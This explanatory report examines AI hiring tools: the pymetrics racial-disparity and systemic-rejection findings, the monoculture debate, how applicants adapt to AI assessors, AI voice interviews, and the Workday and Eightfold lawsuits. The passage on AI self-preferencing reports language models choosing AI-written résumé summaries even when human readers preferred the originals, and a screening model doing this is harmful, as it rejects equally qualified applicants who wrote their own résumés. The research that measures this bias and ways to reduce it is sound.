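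Pymetrics had tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it. In a study that the company funded, researchers examined seven models and confirmed that it had built them under this constraint. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and she mentions a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. The employees used as positive examples may also have been mostly of one race. Her study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

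It also has no evidence about which recruiters or software employers would have used without pymetrics. Stanford HAI's summary therefore goes too far in saying that the tools "increase racial bias", because that claim requires a comparison with those alternatives. Adverse impact alone also doesn't make a process illegal. Legality depends partly on whether a less discriminatory procedure would have met the employer's needs equally well, which the data cannot show.

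Applicants had almost no way to discover any of this, because a rejected applicant knows only her own result and the ratio depends on everyone else's. The researchers could calculate it because pymetrics voluntarily gave them its data, under an agreement that let it remove confidential company information but not block publication. The agreement also gave the company advance notice of negative findings and the right to have any corrective steps described in the publication. The published paper describes none. Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold raise the question of whether a vendor can be held accountable in court.

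### Rejection from every position

When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is called algorithmic monoculture, a person may get no recommendation anywhere. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome systemic rejection. In the simplest case, two employers use the same model and an applicant gets the same score twice. Pymetrics had 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that shared one. More often, different models scored the same stored features and weighted them similarly.

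Of the applicants who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The 10% represents about 3,600 people and the 4% only about 21, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions.

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were unrelated, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418^10, or about 0.016%. The observed rate of 4% is roughly 250 times as high. This comparison probably overstates how much the decisions depend on each other, because it assumes that all positions are equally strict.

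The study's own baseline uses the rejection rates of the positions that each person actually applied to. For an applicant whose *k* positions have rejection rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the chance of total rejection under independent decisions is

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

The baseline is the average of this product over all applicants with *k* applications. To see why it differs from the simple calculation, suppose half the applicants apply only to positions that reject 20% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 64%. The average rejection rate is 42%, so the simple calculation puts the chance of ten rejections at 0.42^10, or about 0.017%. But people in the second group have a 1.15% chance, so the average across both groups is about 0.58%, about 34 times higher, even though all the decisions are independent.

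Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline at every number of applications, and the difference was far too large to be explained by chance. Each person's results were therefore correlated across positions, but the shared vendor may not have caused all of the correlation. Independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same people if some applicants were weaker than others.

Bommasani and colleagues address this with data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They counted applications with the same name and main characteristics as coming from one person. Applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as independent decisions would predict. Among those with four applications, the expected rate was 33.3% and the observed rate was 28.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

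This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Without strong and weak applicants, one company's rejection would hardly predict another's, whatever method the companies used to choose. The fictitious applications therefore cannot show that employers judge real applicants independently, or that correlated rejections are specific to algorithmic hiring. A better test would follow the same real people as they apply to employers that use different vendors.

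### What applying more widely would change

The models always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could also test how applicants would have fared at other employers. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939. Each of these people got a recommendation from at least 52 models, or 11%.

Those 52 models may be of no use to an applicant if they are for jobs in another country or profession. A second simulation therefore drew at random only from models that had at least one applicant in common with a model the person had faced. The average person had 145 such models. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

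About 84% of applicants applied to just one pymetrics position, and only 19 of the 3.4 million applied to twenty or more. Applicants could also apply to employers that did not use pymetrics. Bana advises job seekers to apply across different roles and industries, because more applications through the same system may not produce a new evaluation.

### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work

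Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm does not generally exclude more people from jobs. They consider an extreme case in which every firm uses the same ranking and hires automatically. The first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job, just as they would if the firms used different algorithms. If every firm instead hired everyone above a fixed score, using different algorithms would get more people hired, but only because there would be more jobs.

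This is a good answer to the claim that systemic rejection raises unemployment, and nothing in the pymetrics data contradicts it. If pymetrics had recommended more people, more people would have competed for the same vacancies. However, Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that firms may all pursue the same candidates and fail to fill some posts.

Their model is less reassuring for the individual applicant. In the model, a firm that loses its first choice moves down the list. But an average pymetrics position had about 1,400 recommended applicants, so an employer would never need to go below the threshold unless it had a great many vacancies. An applicant who scored 0.45 for every position would therefore not be next in line at any employer.

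Kathleen Creel, another of the pymetrics researchers, argues in a separate manuscript that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human will consider them. She thinks people rejected by every screen could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She favours adding some randomness to each firm's screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants who are screened out may still have had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had one when the season began. They add that passing a screen is worth little to someone who never learns of it and doesn't get the job.

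The sports comparison fits an applicant's first pymetrics application better than later ones, because she has a chance before she plays the games. If she applies to a second employer a month later, she cannot play again, and the next model uses her stored results.

The same feature weakens Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the worry that a shared algorithm will reject the same people year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm will take account of things that change, such as new qualifications and recent job performance. They make a similar point about people's ability to improve their prospects through effort, and call a shared algorithm based only on unchangeable features a caricature. Pymetrics came close to that caricature for 330 days at a time, because its models used neither qualifications nor job performance and an applicant could not replace her results. The worry therefore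 still applies to pymetrics, but as an objection to the storage rule, and a vendor could address much of it by letting people replay the games sooner.

Hedden and Raghavan find that whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to shut out a racial group depends on the algorithms. If each available algorithm ranked all members of some racial group last, sharing one would shut out the group it ranked last, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. The pymetrics study covers only one vendor, so it cannot show which case applies. Its findings on adverse impact hold either way, since a disparity at one employer is a problem whatever software other employers use.

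Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect. In the pymetrics study, for example, a single dataset let the researchers test hundreds of positions, which would otherwise have required the cooperation of 156 employers. But this depends on the vendor opening its records, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing so.

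The strongest objections to sharing an algorithm concern information. When firms judge candidates independently, one firm can hire a good candidate whom another has underrated. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates of varying quality. Firms with separate, imperfect estimates hired better people on average than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, so Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing an algorithm is not in itself the problem.

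They acknowledge that combining many assessments this way may be impractical, and that real recruiters and algorithms often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of having several. Pymetrics's models all relied on one session of largely the same games, so their assessments were not independent, and averaging their scores would repeat any error in how that session represented the applicant.

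A shared algorithm can also make it harder for employers to learn from experience. Firms that always hire whoever currently looks best get no new information about the people they have underrated. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Compared with firms that all started with the same limited information, firms that started with different information made better choices overall and ended with a more accurate picture of who the best candidates were. Pooling all the initial information improved the choices further but did not make the final picture more accurate.

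An employer can address this without changing vendors. In Smith's interview, Bana recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they fare. Some would be people the software would have rejected, so the employer would learn how such people do in the job.

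## How applicants behave when software assesses them

Pymetrics' scores depended on how people played its games, and people may play differently when they expect software to judge them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a game-based assessment from another company, Equalture. Equalture had not told them who would assess them, but on average they suspected that an algorithm did most of the assessment. Those who suspected this more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was weak (0.12) and relies on self-reports. Experiments by the same researchers give stronger evidence.

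### What applicants think an AI wants

In one experiment, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. At least four days later they answered again, some with a different assessor. People who switched between a human and an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical for the AI, averaging 6.00 compared with 5.52 for the human.

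Participants believed AI gives more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor does. To test whether this belief caused the shift, Goergen and colleagues asked some people to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These people then presented themselves as less analytical than those who expected a human. Applicants were therefore adapting to their beliefs about the software, which may be wrong. Pymetrics compared applicants with an employer's current staff, so someone who played more analytically than usual could have hurt their chances if the staff had played intuitively.

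The shift also appeared when something was at stake. To qualify for a pool of paid research participants, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. If a person favours neither kind, the ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 18, and a lower sum means the person described themselves as more analytical. The median was 18 for a human assessor and 16 for an algorithm. In a later experiment with the same task, some people learned that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median was 19, between 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Telling applicants that a human makes the final decision therefore reduces the effect but does not remove it.

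These shifts are modest, but they can matter near a threshold. If an employer wanted scores above 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would pass only when an AI assessed them. That figure depends on the threshold, and some people would have crossed it anyway, because few give identical answers to the same questions days apart.

People may also work differently when an AI evaluates their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and told them whether an AI or humans would evaluate their work. Those who expected an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was of lower quality than that of people who produced the same amount for a human. Those who expected an AI also used outside tools such as language models more often, though this does not seem to explain the difference.

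### Strategic classification

Applicants who know what raises a score can work out how much effort a higher score is worth. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The employer chooses a rule knowing that applicants will change whatever it measures.

Suppose an applicant is qualified if her true score, the one she would get without special effort, is at least 0.50. Passing is worth 10 units of effort to her, and each unit raises her score by 0.01, so she can gain up to 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, everyone with a true score of at least 0.40 can pass. The employer can raise the threshold to 0.60. If effort raises everyone's score at the same rate, exactly the qualified applicants pass again, but those with true scores between 0.50 and 0.60 now need extra effort to do so. An applicant with a true score of 0.52, for example, needs 8 units of effort, whereas she needed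 none under the old threshold.

If her cost is 200 per unit, she can gain only 0.05. She reaches 0.57 and fails, although she is qualified. In general, an applicant passes if

true score ≥ threshold − (value of passing / cost per unit)

| Cost per unit | Largest possible gain | Lowest true score that passes a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

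No single threshold is right for all three groups. Lowering it to 0.55 would let in qualified applicants with high costs, but also people with true scores of 0.45 whose cost is 100 and people with true scores of 0.35 whose cost is 50. The cost could be the price of interview coaching, the time practice takes from a parent of small children, or the difficulty of writing in a second language.

The example assumes that applicants' spending changes only their scores. If the woman who scored 0.52 instead takes a course and becomes better at the job, the employer gets a better employee and has no reason to raise the threshold. Employers should therefore prefer measures that people can improve only by getting better at the work. Effort that teaches applicants nothing can still be informative if good candidates find it easier than weak ones do. Written job applications were once informative partly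 for this reason.

### When a tailored application costs almost nothing

On Freelancer.com, workers bid for one-off jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there from 2021 to mid-2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to rate how closely proposals engaged with the job post. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal rated one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26. The same worker got higher ratings when they spent longer on a proposal, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal on average, but that was enough to show employers that they had read the post.

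After language models spread, ratings rose and the average number of applications per job increased from 29 to 63. The same improvement in rating was now worth about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write had lower ratings. A high rating also no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job. People, not software, read these proposals, so the change came from applicants' use of AI. A screening model that scored the same text would lose the same information.

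Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before ChatGPT and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages were 5% lower. More able workers tended to have higher costs for doing a job, so they were hired less often when employers had to choose mostly on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics did little to help employers identify able workers, because these characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

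In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs to study what happened when the platform launched its writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52%. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%, which could favour established workers over newcomers. Total hiring, job completion and wages did not detectably change.

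The totals could have stayed steady even if jobs shifted from more able to less able workers, as in the simulation. The steady wages fit the simulation less well. One likely reason is that the real change was smaller than the simulated one, since workers wrote only 16.8% of the letters with the tool and tailoring kept about half of its correlation with callbacks. The letters may also still have reflected effort. The same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing an AI draft, although workers may also edit more carefully when a job suits them.

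Some qualified applicants probably benefit from tools that make writing easier. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a model to show that applicants' access to generative AI can make an evaluator's judgments more or less accurate. In their experiments on hiring and start-up investing, access to ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 4% to 9%, but raised it for people from non-English-speaking countries. Clumsy English may have been hiding these people's ability. If so, they resemble the applicant at 0.52 with high costs, and the tool removed much of their disadvantage. Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wiles and others in which simpler writing software improved workers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied.

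### Language models that prefer their own résumés

When an employer uses a language model to read applications, an applicant's chances may depend on whether she used one to write hers. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the one it judged stronger.

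The larger models chose their own summaries more often, by 67 to 82 percentage points after adjustment for measurable features of the writing. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own version about 91% of the time. Better writing does not seem to explain the whole gap, because three of the models also chose their own summaries when human readers preferred the original.

The term "self-preference" may be too narrow. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap against human writing, but it showed no strong preference for its own summaries over LLaMA 3.3's and preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Of the three models compared, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries, by 12 to 15.5 points. Applicants may therefore get much of the advantage from any capable language model, without having to guess which one the employer uses.

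Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each had a human-written and an AI-written résumé, and the models picked four finalists from the ten résumés. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The advantage in real hiring is probably smaller, because each candidate's two résumés differed only in style, whereas real applicants also differ in experience and skills. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

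Even so, the adaptation here clearly changes only the score, because both versions of the résumé described the same person. An applicant who writes her own résumé could miss out on an interview despite being just as qualified, and this could happen repeatedly if many employers use similar models.

An employer can reduce the problem with simple changes. When Xu and colleagues instructed the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 61 points and LLaMA 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced the gaps to 30 and 23. However, small models may be worse at recognising a good résumé, so an employer should check that the vote still picks strong candidates.

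### Job interviews with an AI

Automated assessment can also give applicants a better chance to show what they can do. The best evidence comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a telephone interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Recruiters then reviewed the interview and the results of a language and reasoning test.

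| Share of all applications assigned to each interviewer | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interview led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job a month later. These gains did not necessarily reduce other applicants' chances of being hired, because recruiters made an offer to anyone they considered good enough and client companies had a steady demand for staff.

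The AI interviews seem to have improved the match between applicants and jobs. After AI interviews, 56% of offers led to someone who was still employed after a month, compared with 53% after human interviews. That share should have fallen if the AI had merely made weak applicants look better. One month is a short test, but in the abstract of their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of those hired.

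In the transcripts, half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the fourteen possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Applicants also had more exchanges with the AI than with human interviewers and asked it fewer questions. In the human interviews, this pattern was associated with more job offers. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian argues that the AI draws out information that predicts who will suit the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that automated interviews may reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. This is less of a concern for jobs that mostly involve talking to customers than for jobs such as warehouse work.

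Other differences may have contributed. AI interviews took place sooner, which matters when applicants are talking to several recruitment firms at once. Recruiters also conducted the human interviews they judged, but they judged AI interviews from recordings and transcripts. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

Some applicants may have done worse with the AI despite the average gain. In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to continue with the AI, and in 7% the system had technical problems. Applicants who answered a survey found the AI less natural but were about equally satisfied overall. Among those who had spoken to the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those who had spoken to a recruiter. This difference is encouraging but rests on few reports, since only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it.

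Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. They had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a human, with an average of 3.14 out of 6 in language compared with 3.37, so an employer can learn something about applicants' ability from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the same experiment. In the model, applicants gain from having a choice if firms ignore which interviewer they pick. If firms use the choice as evidence of ability, weaker applicants are worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when everyone knows how the firm will use the information.

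In PSG's remote interviews, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been given it by lottery. Applicants would lose that protection if the firm let everyone choose, because recruiters could then tell from the recording alone what each applicant had picked.

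## The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits: who answers for a screening score

Some job applicants have sued the companies that sell screening software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers argue that a vendor is liable for discrimination in the same way as an employer. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants argue that a candidate's score is a consumer report, which the candidate should be able to inspect and dispute like a credit report. Both vendors deny the claims. No court has found that Workday discriminated or that Eightfold owed applicants these rights.

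### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 without getting one. He sent one application, for a customer service job at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

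His main legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear which tools were used in a discriminatory way or by whom.

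Mobley filed a more detailed complaint, and in July 2024 Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), compares his record to that of a hundred qualified applicants with his traits who all fail to get a job at one employer. She also thought the night-time rejections made it plausible that software had decided. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the order establishes only that Mobley would have a case if he could prove them. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

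A long run of rejections is weaker proof. According to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a Workday witness testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application had this chance independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But one person's applications are not independent, as the pymetrics data showed, and a run of rejections does not show whether the cause was the applicant's age, race, disability or something employers may lawfully consider.

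### From software vendor to agent

Workday's first defence was that discrimination law does not cover a software vendor. Lin rejected this in five steps:

1. The federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination apply to employers, and Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent" of one.
2. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have treated an outside company as such an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. In one case, the company administered a pension plan and used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women.
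3. Choosing which applicants to reject and which to interview is a traditional function of employers.
4. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had delegated this function to Workday. He quoted its website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".
5. The law looks at which function the employer delegated, so it makes no difference whether software or a person in an office performs it.

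Not every software company becomes an agent in this way. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet, removes everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is liable, because the employer made the choice.

Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. The law uses that term for businesses that find workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley on both this claim and the agent theory, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

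Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, not the agents themselves. It relied on an earlier appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable, and said that any gap in the law was for Congress to fill. Lin ruled that the argument about agents came too late and was wrong in any case. The earlier decision protected individuals with limited means whom their employer could easily control, and Workday is not in that position.

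Lin tested Workday's view with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. This is the strongest argument for her reading, because only the vendor in the example could have prevented the harm.

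The case is harder when the software only recommends. An employer has clearly delegated the decision if the software rejects people before anyone has looked at their applications, but if the software gives a recruiter a score, the employer can say that it kept the decision and bought advice. Lin's order covers tools that recommend some candidates and reject others, but Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that her conclusion relied heavily on how much the software automates and how much authority it has.

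Experiments suggest that the answer could differ between employers, since recommendations swayed the résumé reviewers far more than scores swayed the admissions officers. A rule that made vendors liable only for automatic rejections would encourage them to add a human approval step, which would shield them from liability even if it didn't protect applicants.

### The age collective and the 1.1 billion rejections

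In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. People must choose to join a collective action, whereas a class action generally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

The legal standard for this first step is low. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Lin reasoned that whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants could be shown with the same evidence for everyone, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if discrimination had been that widespread, its scale would not justify leaving the people affected without notice.

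In July 2025 the judge expanded the case to include applicants screened with the AI features of HiredScore, which Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She approved a plan for notifying applicants that December, and the deadline to join was in March 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined.

News reports often illustrate the scale of the case with the number of rejected applications. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) writes that, according to court filings, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software during the relevant period. Sellers infers that hundreds of millions of applicants could belong to the collective.

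The 1.1 billion figure counts applications, and one person can submit a hundred of them. It also does not show that AI rejected anyone, because a recruiter who reads a résumé and then rejects it in Workday is using Workday's software too. About 330 million applications did not lead to an offer in 2024. At that rate, the total would pass 1.1 billion in under three and a half years even if every employer chose by hand and without bias. The total cannot show whether older applicants were rejected more often than younger ones, because it does not separate the two groups. It does give a sense of how many people a flaw in the software could affect if most employers used the AI features.

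### Rulings on age, California law and signs of disability

In March 2026 Judge Lin had to decide whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday argued that it does not, because two federal appeals courts had ruled that way and Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. Workday also argued that a 2017 decision by Lin's court in favour of applicants no longer stood, because the Supreme Court has since told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

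Lin sided with the applicants. She wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, and that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. She was also persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants. The opposing appeals court decisions give Workday a serious argument if it appeals. The whole age collective depends on this point.

The same ruling dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software could disadvantage her. They then amended the complaint to allege that the tools used signs that often go with illness, such as employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Lin let this claim proceed in June. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that Workday had objected only to the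 late addition of the theory and had not argued that the allegations were insufficient. The June ruling therefore does little to settle whether employment gaps can legally serve as a proxy for disability, and it does not address whether Workday's tools use them that way.

The June ruling's larger effect is on claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday argued that the law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. The plaintiffs replied that Workday designed, trained and ran the screening tools from its California headquarters, and Lin found this enough for the claims to continue. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if the employer was, because an agent can be directly liable under California law for its own conduct. Workday won on two smaller points. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and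 struck out allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

### Workday's case against a group trial

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). She is due to hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

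Workday says it "made none of the decisions" that the plaintiffs challenge. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that because recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

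This argument is stronger now than in 2025, when Lin left such differences to be considered at a later stage. The pymetrics data also support part of it, because adverse impact varied widely between positions. But a court could examine jobs separately within one case, as the researchers did with pymetrics' records.

To belong to the collective, a person must show that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday's second argument is that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that applicants to both groups report the same outcomes, either a rejection or no reply.

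The 500 employers are a problem for the plaintiffs, because an applicant who was never scored has no claim about the score. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence, because most applications fail everywhere, and one would expect rejections at both groups of employers whether or not the features disadvantage older people. A useful test would compare the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants at employers that use the features with the same gap at employers that don't.

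The plaintiffs' legal theory has survived several challenges, but it requires an age disparity, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of one. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Résumés might allow a rough estimate of applicants' ages, since many list a graduation year (Mobley's gives 1995).

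Workday also says that its tools evaluate only job qualifications, that it did not train them to use or identify protected characteristics, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. If the testing is good, its results would be Workday's best defence in the lawsuit. Leaving out protected characteristics is a weaker defence against a disparate-impact claim, because pymetrics' models did not use race either and still produced adverse impact in some positions.

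If Workday wins in March, the 15,000 people would have to pursue their claims individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few could afford to, and a rejection email does not tell an applicant whether a feature was switched on. Workday is also the only defendant, so a ruling that employers made the decisions would not hold any employer responsible for them in this case.

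### A score as a consumer report

The second lawsuit does not require statistics about groups. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking candidates, in a California state court in January 2026. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the complaint by their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and that employers typically review only those who score highly. It also alleges that Eightfold collects data that applicants never submitted, such as social media profiles, location data and internet activity.

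The Eightfold lawsuit relies mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed partly out of concern that people were losing jobs over reports they had never seen. Under the act, a company is a consumer reporting agency if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to provide reports to others. A report counts as a consumer report if it concerns matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics and helps someone decide whether to employ them. The agency must then make certain disclosures and give people a way to review and correct the report, and the plaintiffs say Eightfold did neither.

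Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that a tool's output looks more like a consumer report the further it goes beyond organising facts. A score for "hireability" or cultural fit would be a stronger case than a list of job titles and dates. The source of the data matters too. The complaint cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which said a company could fall under the Act if it generates scores using data from sources other than the employer receiving them. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the Act itself.

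Eightfold disputes the facts as well as the law. It says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or that customers provide. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a July 2026 filing in which Eightfold says it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. If that is right, its product is more like a tool for reading an employer's own files than a background check. The National Law Review says the court may also consider an exemption for information that covers only dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. That exemption would fit an employer's own notes better than a score based on data about other people's careers.

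The case is now in federal court in northern California, where Eightfold has asked the judge to dismiss it. No ruling on that request has been reported.

| | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Kistler v. Eightfold* |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Screening tools disadvantage protected groups | A candidate's score is a consumer report |
| What the plaintiffs must prove | A disparity between groups, and that the tools caused it | That the Act covers Eightfold, and that it skipped required steps |
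| Vendor's main answer | Employers decide whom to reject | It is a software company and does not compile or sell reports |
| What applicants could win | Damages and a court order to change the practice | Damages, and access to their reports with a chance to correct them |
| Next step | Hearing on 9 March 2027 | Ruling on the request to dismiss |

The plaintiffs in *Kistler* do not have to prove bias, and the Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a million applicants, that would be $100 million to $1 billion. A violation would require a report to an employer, and most of the billion profiles in Eightfold's database may never have led to one, so the National Law Review exaggerates the risk by citing the size of the database.

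Applicants would benefit most from winning the right to see the report before an employer acts on it. Someone whose profile listed the wrong job title could have it corrected and might move above the threshold. A right to correct errors helps less when every fact is accurate and only the prediction is doubtful, because no record proves that a score of 2 should have been a 4. Seeing their own reports would also not show applicants whether older or Black candidates receive lower scores on average.

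### What remains without federal enforcement

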